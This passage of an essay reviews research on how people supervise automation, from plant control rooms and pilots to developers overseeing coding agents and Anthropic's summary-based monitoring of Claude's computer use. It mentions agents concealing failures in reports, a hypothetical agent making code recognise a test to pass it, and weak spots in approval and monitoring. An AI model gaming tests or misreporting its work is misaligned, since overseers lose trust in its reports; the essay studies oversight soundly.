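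Operators also changed the control room to suit themselves. If a tank was filling and would need attention at a certain level, an operator might set the alarm to that level as a reminder. Operators found ways to quiet alarms that kept going off for no useful reason. Some left the door of a chart recorder open to make that recorder stand out among dozens of identical ones.

When the instruments weren't enough, operators phoned colleagues in the plant and asked them to look at a piece of equipment, or went to look themselves. People in the field could hear a pump or notice a leak that no sensor would record. Operators still relied on direct observation, but they did less of it themselves and decided when they needed it.

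This is good evidence that skilled monitoring is active work, but Mumaw's team did not test how much each practice helped, and some carry risks. An operator who knows that a sensor is faulty can ignore its false readings but may also ignore a true one, as operators did at Three Mile Island because of the leaking valve. If someone moves an alarm to use it as a reminder, it may no longer give its original warning. The practices probably work best when the whole crew knows about them.

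### Displays that show the physics

Operators shouldn't have to make up for poor displays with open doors and phone calls, and some designers have tried to build better displays. In *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed that a display should show the constraints on a process, including physical laws, so that an operator can see when something has broken them. "Ecological" refers to a psychological theory of how people perceive their surroundings.

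Three principles for display design are based on Rasmussen's distinction between acting from skill, from rules and from knowledge. To support skilled action, operators should be able to act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve open on the screen. To support rule-following, each visual sign should correspond consistently to one real constraint, so that following the sign does not mislead the operator when conditions change. To support reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the display should show the plant at several levels, from its purpose, through the flows of mass and energy, to individual pumps and pipes.

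Vicente and his colleagues tested the idea on a simulated plant with two heated water tanks. For each tank, if V is the volume of water and water neither leaks out nor enters from anywhere unexpected, then

rate of change of V = inflow − outflow.

An ordinary display might show the tank, the valves and the water level. The ecological display also shows inflow as a horizontal bar above the tank and outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay constant. The line leans one way when inflow is greater and the level should rise, and the other way when outflow is greater and the level should fall.

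Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 liters a minute flow in and 7 flow out. The tank should gain 3 liters a minute. If the line is leaning but the level is not rising, either 3 liters a minute are escaping somewhere or one of the instruments is wrong. The operator can see the contradiction without subtracting. A similar drawing does the same for heat.

The designer did not have to anticipate this leak, because a cracked pipe, a stuck valve and a hole in the tank all upset the same balance. This is an advantage over an alarm, which usually responds only to conditions that someone chose beforehand. Seeing the imbalance gives an operator something like the fire captain's sense that the heat, the quiet and the water did not fit together.

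A balance of this kind would also have been more useful at Three Mile Island than a light that showed only the command sent to the valve. If more coolant was leaving than entering, the display would have shown a loss regardless of that command. But it would have needed a trustworthy measure of the amount of water in the reactor, which the plant did not have. Reising and Sanderson (2004) studied this dependence with a simulated pasteurizer and reported the result in their title, *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis with an Ecological Interface*.

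### How well ecological displays work

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had six people run the simulated tanks almost every weekday for six months, three with an ecological display and three with a more conventional one. On routine tasks, the two groups were about equally fast on average, but the ecological group was more consistent. People with the conventional display occasionally took much longer than usual, even after months of practice. In related experiments, people with the ecological display were better at diagnosing faults.

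Each group had only three people. The ecological display also included information that the conventional one left out, such as flow rates, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the way the display drew the physics rather than from the extra data.

Burns and colleagues (2008) ran a more realistic test with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Ecological displays helped the operators understand what was happening, but mainly in scenarios that their written procedures did not cover. The displays offered no clear advantage where procedures applied. Vicente and Rasmussen would have predicted roughly this result, since they designed the approach to help people handle events nobody had anticipated. A test using only familiar faults could therefore miss the benefit of such a display.

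Bainbridge raised a different worry about good displays nine years before Vicente and Rasmussen published their principles. People remember information better when they have had to think about it. She speculated that if operators could take in a display without effort, they might learn little about how the plant works and be lost when the display fails.

The six-month experiment gave her some support. Christoffersen and his colleagues found that an ecological display could lead to a deep understanding of the process, but only in participants who thought about what it showed them. Those who just reacted to the shapes on the screen could become good at the task and still understand the process poorly. With so few participants, the finding is only suggestive, but it fits the story of the crew who saw a thin spot on their screen and did not know what it was.

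### What would play the part of physics for an AI agent

A designer can make an ecological display for a water tank because the designer knows the constraints on the tank. For example, water cannot vanish, and that holds even during faults nobody has anticipated. Designers can't make this kind of display for a process whose constraints they don't know.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and argue that using agents for a long time wears down the abilities that supervising them requires. They also point out that nobody can list all the ways an agent might act or fail, because developers build agents to find their own way through a task. Nobody can list all the ways a plant might fail either, so this alone does not rule out an ecological display. The harder problem for such a display is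 that no law comparable to the conservation of mass connects what an agent is supposed to do with what it does.

The nearest equivalent may be bookkeeping. Computers can keep exact records of the files an agent changes, the programs it runs, the addresses it contacts and the money it spends. A display could compare these records with what the agent had permission to do, or with its own account of its work. If an agent reports that it ran 40 tests and the records show 12, a supervisor can see the discrepancy without knowing its cause.

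Such a display would guard against a modern version of the valve light problem. A message that a backup is complete may mean only that the agent gave the command to make one. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports, so the records would have to come from somewhere the agent cannot write to.

But an agent can keep all of these accounts in order and still do the wrong thing. Suppose someone asks it to fix a program that fails a test, and it changes the program to recognize the test and return the expected answer. It has edited a file it was allowed to edit, run the test it was told to run, and truthfully reported that the test passed. The accounts show no error, even though the program is still broken. Tasks with an exact standard, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check step by step, are most like the water tank. For most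 other work, a designer can display the limits on an agent's resources and permissions, but has no equation for whether the agent is doing what the person wanted.

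## Experiments in which people are handed a machine's assessment

An operator with a good display still has to work out what is happening in the plant. Software can take over that step too, giving the operator an assessment or a recommended action. At the end of their 2005 study of problem detection, Klein's team predicted that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation would notice the early signs of a problem more slowly than people who had to assess the situation themselves.

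The prediction follows from their data/frame model. An appraisal already contains a frame, and a person who accepts that frame without going through the data has fewer expectations of their own that an odd fact could violate. Klein's team offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it. It concerns only how quickly people notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. Most of the relevant experiments measure something else, such as whether people accept a bad recommendation or reach the right answer on a familiar kind of case.

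### Airline pilots and a bad route

Klein's team based the hypothesis partly on an experiment about flying around storms. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a map of the United States with current and forecast weather, and asked them to decide what an aircraft already in the air should do. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. Each used one of three versions of the flight-planning software, ten pilots per version.

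In the first version, the pilot sketched a route by clicking navigation points in sequence, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third version kept these features and also suggested a route as soon as the case appeared on the screen.

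All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer first suggested a poor route, which ran east between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. The software took the weather forecast as certain, so it treated a narrow gap on the forecast map as no riskier than a wide one. A better route ran to the west, and the computer would have proposed it to any pilot who allowed a little turbulence and rain.

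One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose the eastern route, compared with three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who received one automatically. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the groups are very small. If the software made no difference, a gap at least as wide as one against four would occur about 30 percent of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Several found the western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence on the last third. That left the computer's route, which they accepted without examining the storms on either side as closely. One of them said afterward that he would have preferred to go west.

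The first case shows more clearly how the software affected what pilots noticed. A line of storms lay across the route from Portland toward Chicago, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a suggestion from the computer, 18 took its route, which passed close to the storms. Only two of the 10 sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

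Layton and colleagues traced the difference to the moment when a pilot sketching a northern route had to decide where to go after a certain navigation point. To decide, he had to zoom in on that part of the map, where he could see that one possible leg ran close to the storm's forecast position. This made him wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a complete route on the national map and saw that it cleared the weather. They had the same forecast and map, but their task didn't require them to examine that area closely.

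The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty. They had not realized that this would matter in the first case, because they had not thought through the storm's possible movements either.

Sketching had its own drawbacks, and pilots who did it could still miss a problem. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel than going north. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 went north. In the San Antonio case, one sketcher went around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the computer's bad route without having seen the suggestion. He picked each leg by avoiding the nearest storm and never compared the whole route with the alternative.

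*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the same researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan flights. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) concluded from both experiments that an early suggestion from the computer affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions.

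This supports the reasoning behind the hypothesis fairly well, but it supports the hypothesis itself only indirectly. The pilots knew from the start that the weather was a problem. They did have to notice a flaw in a plan without being warned about it, but the researchers scored the routes they chose and did not measure how soon the pilots became worried.

### Missing what the computer does not mention

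Pilots also have to notice trouble when the automation proposes something and waits for approval. Olson and Sarter tested this in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction asked for incompatible things, and in others, the automation was about to carry out a sound instruction in an unsuitable way.

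The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation was going to do more than they expected. To object, a pilot had to work out what the aircraft would do several steps later, with little help from the displays.

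This was a test of detection, since the pilots had to find each conflict themselves. But every pilot used the automation, so the experiment can't show whether pilots who planned the descent themselves would have noticed more. It does show that requiring someone's consent is a weak safeguard if they can't foresee what they are consenting to.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working with and without a computer aid, using students instead of pilots. The students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, and the aid was usually right. When it failed to report an event, students who had the aid were more likely to miss the event than students working without it. Students with the aid also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though the gauges, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted those recommendations.

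Researchers now divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Dratsch's radiologists made the first kind when they copied a wrong category. Klein's team were concerned with something close to the second kind, as is anyone who has to rely on a summary. When a summary leaves out an event, the reader has no reason to open the record, whereas a wrong statement would at least have given them something to check.

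The students' result bears more directly on the 2005 prediction than the flight-planning result does, because it compares people with and without a machine's help on events they had to spot. But the students missed known kinds of events. They knew which gauges to watch and what counted as abnormal, while the instructor who stopped at the incubator had no list of what to look for.

### Out of the loop

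People who watch an automated process can lose track of it and then cope badly when they have to take over. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, by Endsley and Kiris (1995), reports the standard experiment on this. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by experts. In some conditions the system gave advice, in others it acted unless the person objected, and in one it decided everything. The system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

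After the automation failed, people who had been working with full automation took longer to decide than people who had been doing the task by hand. They could still report the basic facts about as well as anyone, but they understood less well what those facts meant. The losses were smaller among people who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

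The trainee nurse from the neonatal ward had a similar gap in her understanding, though for a different reason. If automation leaves people with this gap, a quiz on the facts will make them look better informed than they are. But the experiment measured how people recovered after the expert system stopped working, not whether they would notice, unprompted, that it had begun to go wrong.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked the systems by how much of the work the machine did. As the machine did more, people and machine together performed better in routine conditions, but people tended to understand the situation less well and do worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the machine chose an action rather than only helping people analyze information.

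This meta-analysis is the most general evidence available on the trade-off between routine performance and handling failures. Experience with a good system can be reassuring because people see the improvement in routine performance every day, whereas the harm appears only in failures, which are rare. However, the meta-analysis covers mostly simulated tasks, and its failures are faults that experimenters had planned and knew how to score. It supports the expectation that people will handle a machine's mistakes less well, but it does not show how much later they will notice a problem that the experimenters had not anticipated either.

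### Software that criticizes instead of recommending

The best counterexample comes from hospital blood banks. Before some transfusions, a medical technologist has to find out which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because the wrong donor blood could provoke a dangerous reaction. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of red cells whose surface markers are known and sees which cells react. If a cell carrying a certain marker doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out the matching antibody. But weak reactions and combinations of antibodies can make this reasoning go wrong.

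Philip Smith, who had worked on the flight-planning study, developed software for this task with Stephanie Guerlain and others. Technologists marked their conclusions on the screen as they worked, and the software checked them for mistakes instead of starting with an answer of its own. For example, if someone ruled out an antibody that the results did not exclude, the software flagged the mistake and explained it.

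In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used the software with others who had no computer support. Across four cases, the group with the software made fewer misdiagnoses, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 200,000 tries. Even in the one case that the software was not fully equipped to handle, technologists who had it still tended to do better than those who did not, whereas the pilots had tended to do worse when a problem exceeded their computer's abilities.

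That last result is a trend on a single case, so it is weak evidence. It still matters most here because it concerns a situation the designers' rules did not cover. Klein's team cited the group's 1999 paper on the system, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, as evidence that people and software together could handle cases that were difficult for either alone.

The comparison with no support doesn't show whether the criticism itself helped or whether any competent software would have helped as much. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, a 1990s paper by Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, reports a small pilot study of this question with 32 certified technologists. One design completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other criticized the technologist's own analysis. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the design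 that completed parts of the analysis for them.

So a computer's opinion doesn't always make people worse at noticing trouble. Both designs contained expert knowledge about antibodies, but they differed in whether the person had reasoned about the case before seeing the computer's opinion.

The critiquing software also had limits, because it could flag only mistakes that its designers knew how to recognize. The experiments scored whether technologists identified the right antibodies, which is accuracy on a known type of problem. If the software also left them better able to notice problems it could not flag, the likely reason is that they still did the analysis themselves.

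### Why the order of work matters

Doing the task first gives a person something to compare with the machine's answer. A technologist who has ruled out six antibodies knows which of those decisions felt uncertain. If the software then flags one the technologist was confident about, the technologist can ask whether the software is wrong about the case. Someone who receives the finished answer has to judge it mostly by whether it looks reasonable, and a wrong answer from good software usually does.

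Order also affects where people look, as it did for the pilots who never zoomed in on the storm. The first answer people see becomes the standard for judging the others. Mitchell and colleagues link this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value or answer one sees. They cite research in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own.

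The blood bank studies changed two things at once, though, since the technologists did more of the work and did it earlier. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of order. In that study, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Some saw the AI's findings at the start, and others had to record a provisional reading first. Those who recorded a reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a provisional reading did not make them take longer.

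Making a judgment before seeing the machine's assessment therefore keeps a person independent, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, because it weakens the influence of good advice as well as bad. In a screening program, that could easily lower overall accuracy. Working first makes more sense when the person is there mainly to catch the machine's errors, since someone who has already absorbed the machine's view adds little as a check.

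Examining the evidence before seeing the machine's assessment also quickly becomes impractical as the amount of evidence grows. A technologist can analyze a blood sample before consulting the software, but a supervisor can't do the work of several thousand AI agents before reading a report on it.

### From recommendations to written summaries

None of these experiments tested a summary written by an AI, which could be safer or riskier than a recommendation. A summary might do less damage because it doesn't usually tell the reader what to do, and in the meta-analysis by Onnasch's team, the worst effects came when a machine started choosing actions. But a summary normally replaces the record, whereas a system that highlights a radar contact leaves the rest of the radar picture on the screen. Someone reading a summary needs a reason to go and look at the record.

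Summaries can also alter what they describe. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee had ten AI models summarize scientific abstracts and articles, and checked 4,900 of the summaries for conclusions broader than those in the originals. A typical change is to turn a finding about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general, or "was effective" into "is effective". Several of the models broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of their summaries. AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad conclusions.

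Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, and the newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones. All of them are now well out of date, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current models. The type of error still matters because it removes the words that would make a careful reader hesitate. Suppose an agent's log shows that it tested a repair on three of 40 files and that the tests passed. The summary "The agent tested the repair and the tests passed" is true, but a supervisor who reads it will probably not ask about the other 37 files.

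Melumad and Yun tested readers in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (2025), whereas Peters and Chin-Yee only compared texts. In seven online and laboratory experiments with just over 10,000 participants, people learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI's synthesis or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read the synthesis wrote sparser and less original advice, felt less invested in it, and were less likely to persuade the people who received it. This happened even when both groups had been given the same core facts.

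That last condition separates the effect of reading a summary from the effect of reading a bad one. An accurate synthesis still left people with shallower knowledge, apparently because they didn't have to find and connect the pieces themselves. Endsley and Kiris gave the same explanation for their drivers thirty years earlier. But advice about gardening is very different from supervision, and nobody in these experiments had to notice that something was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research in which people took fluent writing, or just the presence of citations, as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. That would make a polished summary harder to doubt, though this research concerns errors in an answer rather than problems in the events the answer describes.

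A direct test of the 2005 hypothesis on summaries would not be hard to design. It could follow Gregg's experiment with nurses, but replace the written cases with logs from an AI agent and give half the readers a running summary instead of the log. Some logs would need to contain a kind of trouble that neither the readers nor the summarizing model had been told to look for, and enough others would need to be uneventful to count false alarms.

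The two groups should also get the same amount of time. In an hour, a person might read one long log properly or summaries of a hundred logs. The person reading the full log would probably notice more in that run, but if only one run in a hundred contains anything wrong, the person reading summaries is much more likely to come across that run.

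## Software developers supervising coding agents

Software developers already use coding agents, which edit a program's files, run commands and test the code they have written. Developers supervise these agents partly through plans, test results and summaries, but they can usually open the code and often the agent's log. Developers' habits therefore give some idea of what supervisors do when the raw record is available but too long to read.

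### Four kinds of oversight

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 people who regularly used agents at work. Thirteen had been programming for at least seven years, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The paper describes four kinds of oversight, each of which lets the developer see something different.

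Before handing over a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. These limits give them no information about the work and cover only failures they have seen or can imagine. Some developers accept the default settings instead.

They also planned the work with the agent, questioning its design and dividing the task into small pieces. Planning lets a developer see how the agent has interpreted the request while a misreading is still easy to correct.

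Developers could watch the agent work by reading its chain of thought and action log, but they rarely did. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often from an indirect sign, such as the run taking unusually long. Much like the firefighter with the imaginary egg timer, one developer used elapsed time as a cue, having learned that an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes or an hour.

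The developers talked most about reviewing the result, usually in a diff, which marks the lines an agent has added or removed. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues might need to know exactly how the code worked. Others found this hard with code they had not written. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. When an agent fixed a mistake, the developer had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

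### What plans, tests and skimming can hide

Most of the developers lacked the time to review everything this way, so they relied on substitutes. Several judged the work largely by the plan, and one of them said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between." Another developer gave an example of how a plan can go wrong. An agent asked for a trip from X to Y with a stop at T may write code for exactly that trip, when the program should let the user choose how long to stop. Someone who reads the plan can catch this mistake, but the plan will not show that the agent later departed from it. A third developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the same project.

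Developers often treated passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. Tests catch changes that break something they cover, and checking them takes much less time than checking the code. But they can't show whether the code meets requirements that nobody wrote a test for. Experienced developers think about security, speed and ease of maintenance without being asked, and all of these are easy to leave out of the tests. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. One developer thought people could stop looking at the code if the tests fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted, but added that a person would have to take full responsibility for those tests.

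Developers skimmed the agent's code instead of reading it. One checked the name and inputs of each method (a named block of code) and asked whether the program needed it. Another checked that no important file was missing. Both could catch something missing or out of place, but they would probably miss a small error inside a method with a sensible name. Some also skimmed the agent's own explanations. One developer estimated that these were wrong about 10 percent of the time and sounded just as confident when they were.

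An expert's glance may be more useful than this suggests, since radiologists could detect cancer in half a second. But the radiologists were looking at the mammogram itself, and researchers had counted their mistakes, while nobody counted how often the developers' glances were right.

The researchers disagreed at first about whether these habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. After going back to the developers' reasons, they called the habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations." They argue that agents produce more than a person can follow, so people settle for oversight that is good enough. They call for a discussion of which shortcuts are worth keeping and which are too risky.

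This seems fair to the developers, although a necessary shortcut can still be unreliable. The three substitutes cover some of each other's gaps, but a fault can get past all of them if it arises after the planning, isn't tested for and looks ordinary. When working on important software, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which one said took no more than about a minute. Agents can now work for hours, which creates many more opportunities for such faults.

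### Approving requests without reading them

Agents also ask for permission during a task, for example to run a command or read a file. Some of these actions can do harm that never shows up in the finished code.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, as did 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either, since 70 percent of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. Only 20 percent of the developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

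These habits are self-reported, and approving quickly can be sensible when a request is routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if that share of the requests were harmless.

The company also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request because they have already seen so many. Testers who got through that many requests may also have been less careful to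 begin with.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had no work of their own to lose. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low, and the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so they would have added almost nothing as a backup. However, the commands were dangerous in ways the designers could anticipate, so the experiment can't show whether people or software would be better at noticing unanticipated trouble.

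Approval requests often give developers little to notice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line, while plans and diffs are more informative. That may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes and only 3 percent of its permission requests, although plans also contain more to disagree with.

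Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Checking each action, whether by a person or an AI model, stopped more of the actions that went too far than rules people had written beforehand. People explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

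Experienced users seem to supervise coding agents differently from new users. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every step, much as nuclear operators chose when to send someone to look at a pump. These figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

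### How much agent-written code people review

Developers usually submit changes to a shared project as a pull request, which others can discuss before someone merges it into the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Sixty-one percent had no recorded review. Of the rest, only AI reviewed 59 percent and only people reviewed 10 percent.

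Many projects also leave human work unreviewed. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 29 percent of the agents' requests had no review, compared with 35 percent of the humans'. There was a bigger difference in how often people reviewed without AI, which they did for 25 percent of the reviewed human-written requests and 8 percent of the reviewed agent-written ones. People can also read code carefully without leaving a record, which these figures would miss.

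Habits may also have improved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human work. But for 40 percent of the agent-written requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' code is independently reviewed more or less often than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and others in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

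Some evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or just more mistakes to fix.

None of these records show whether the reviewer understood the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Sixty-nine percent said line-by-line review could not keep up.

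### Understanding and debugging

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computing students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterward, all the students answered questions about their code, then added features to it without the agent.

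The students who used the agent built a more accurate game the first time, but they understood their code much less. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from a better program. Among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent tended to do worse.

When using the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less. Beginners reading the mammograms likewise matched veterans as long as the AI's suggestions were right. An employer could not tell from the finished programs alone which of these students would supervise an agent well.

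In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave an AI assistant to half of 52 people with programming experience who were learning an unfamiliar code library. On a later quiz taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assisted group was not significantly faster.

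The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to work them out, which is probably how they learned. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the two who had it write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work, so the two who asked questions may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

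Both experiments were short and used AI models that are now old. They show that people can finish a program without learning much about it, but not that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

### Developers who never learn by writing code

Most of the developers in the interviews had learned to program before coding agents existed, but some still used agents for work outside their expertise. One had released a feature written in Go, a language the developer had not known a month before. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues.

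That developer read everything directly but could not judge Go code well, much as the trainee nurse saw the baby's temperature fall without understanding what it meant. Experience with other languages would still have helped the developer catch some kinds of mistakes. Someone who has never learned to program lacks even that experience, so reading the raw record might not help them much.

Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trustworthy intuition was long practice with quick, clear feedback. Writing code provides such feedback because a program often fails within seconds and the programmer has to find out why. If an agent fixes its errors before anyone sees them, a beginner gets a working program but misses much of that feedback.

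*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) argues that skill suffers when AI does the practice for people but may grow faster when AI adds to it. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as more solutions accepted on the first attempt. The evidence is indirect, but it fits the idea that tests without AI can distinguish people who use AI in these two ways, even when their AI-assisted work looks the same.

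Working developers report both effects. In the survey in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64 percent named declining skills as a problem with AI, and 64 percent said they had learned significantly from it. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) cites a study by Hibi in which developers aged 16 to 25 used AI for 70 to 80 percent of their programming. Young developers may eventually learn to recognize bad code by seeing what happens to the programs their agents write. That feedback would come more slowly than an error message and be harder to trace to a particular line.

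## Anthropic's monitoring of AI activity through summaries and scores

A developer who doubts an agent's summary can usually open the code, but an AI company studying how thousands of customers use its models has far more records than anyone could read, and many are private. Anthropic has its AI, Claude, summarize the records and pick out the few that a person should see. The company has published a good deal about how this works and about times when its staff missed something.

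### From a long record to a short summary

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The usual safeguards were classifiers, programs that label one interaction at a time as harmful or harmless, and these did not suit the new ability very well. A customer who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and each click looks the same in both cases. Classifiers also mostly find the kinds of harm their designers trained them to find, and nobody yet knew how people would misuse a model that could click and type.

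*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method meant to deal with both problems. First, a model summarizes each interaction, meaning everything the user gave Claude and what Claude did in reply. An interaction, including screenshots, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), while its summary has a few hundred. The summary follows a set outline, which includes what the user was trying to do and what happened in the real world as a result.

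Next, the model summarizes the summaries. It can read hundreds of them at once, so a single report can usually cover one user's activity. The report breaks the activity down into types, discusses possible harms and cites examples. The model also grades the harm using written definitions of several tiers, and the grade helps determine which reports a person will review.

The reviewer starts with the report on the user. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. A confirmed violation can lead to a warning or a ban. Another Anthropic system, Clio, groups summaries from many users to show broad patterns of use.

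A 300-token summary of a 200,000-token interaction is more than 99.8 percent shorter than the original. But the second round of summarizing can reveal something that was not visible before. Nobody could recognize a click farm from one click, just as no nurse could see the small changes across thousands of heartbeats that the HeRO monitor detects.

### Explosives that nobody had listed

Anthropic also told the model to flag obviously harmful activity that its instructions did not describe. The model then flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors (chemicals used to make explosives) and other components, which the instructions had not explicitly covered.

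So a supervisor who sees only summaries can sometimes learn of a problem that nobody told the system to report. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might well not have flagged the purchases. The summarizing model could presumably identify them as dangerous because of its general training, and the open-ended instruction allowed it to do so.

Still, the purchases were a familiar kind of harm, even though they were unlisted. Almost anyone who saw them would have been worried, just as anyone on the cruiser could see that more than 30 aircraft were coming from the wrong direction. The outline also includes a question about the user's intentions, so the summary was likely to mention an attempted purchase. Detecting a sign as slight as a baby's mottled skin would be a harder test. We also can't tell from one success how many other unlisted harms the model missed.

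### What 96 and 98 percent leave open

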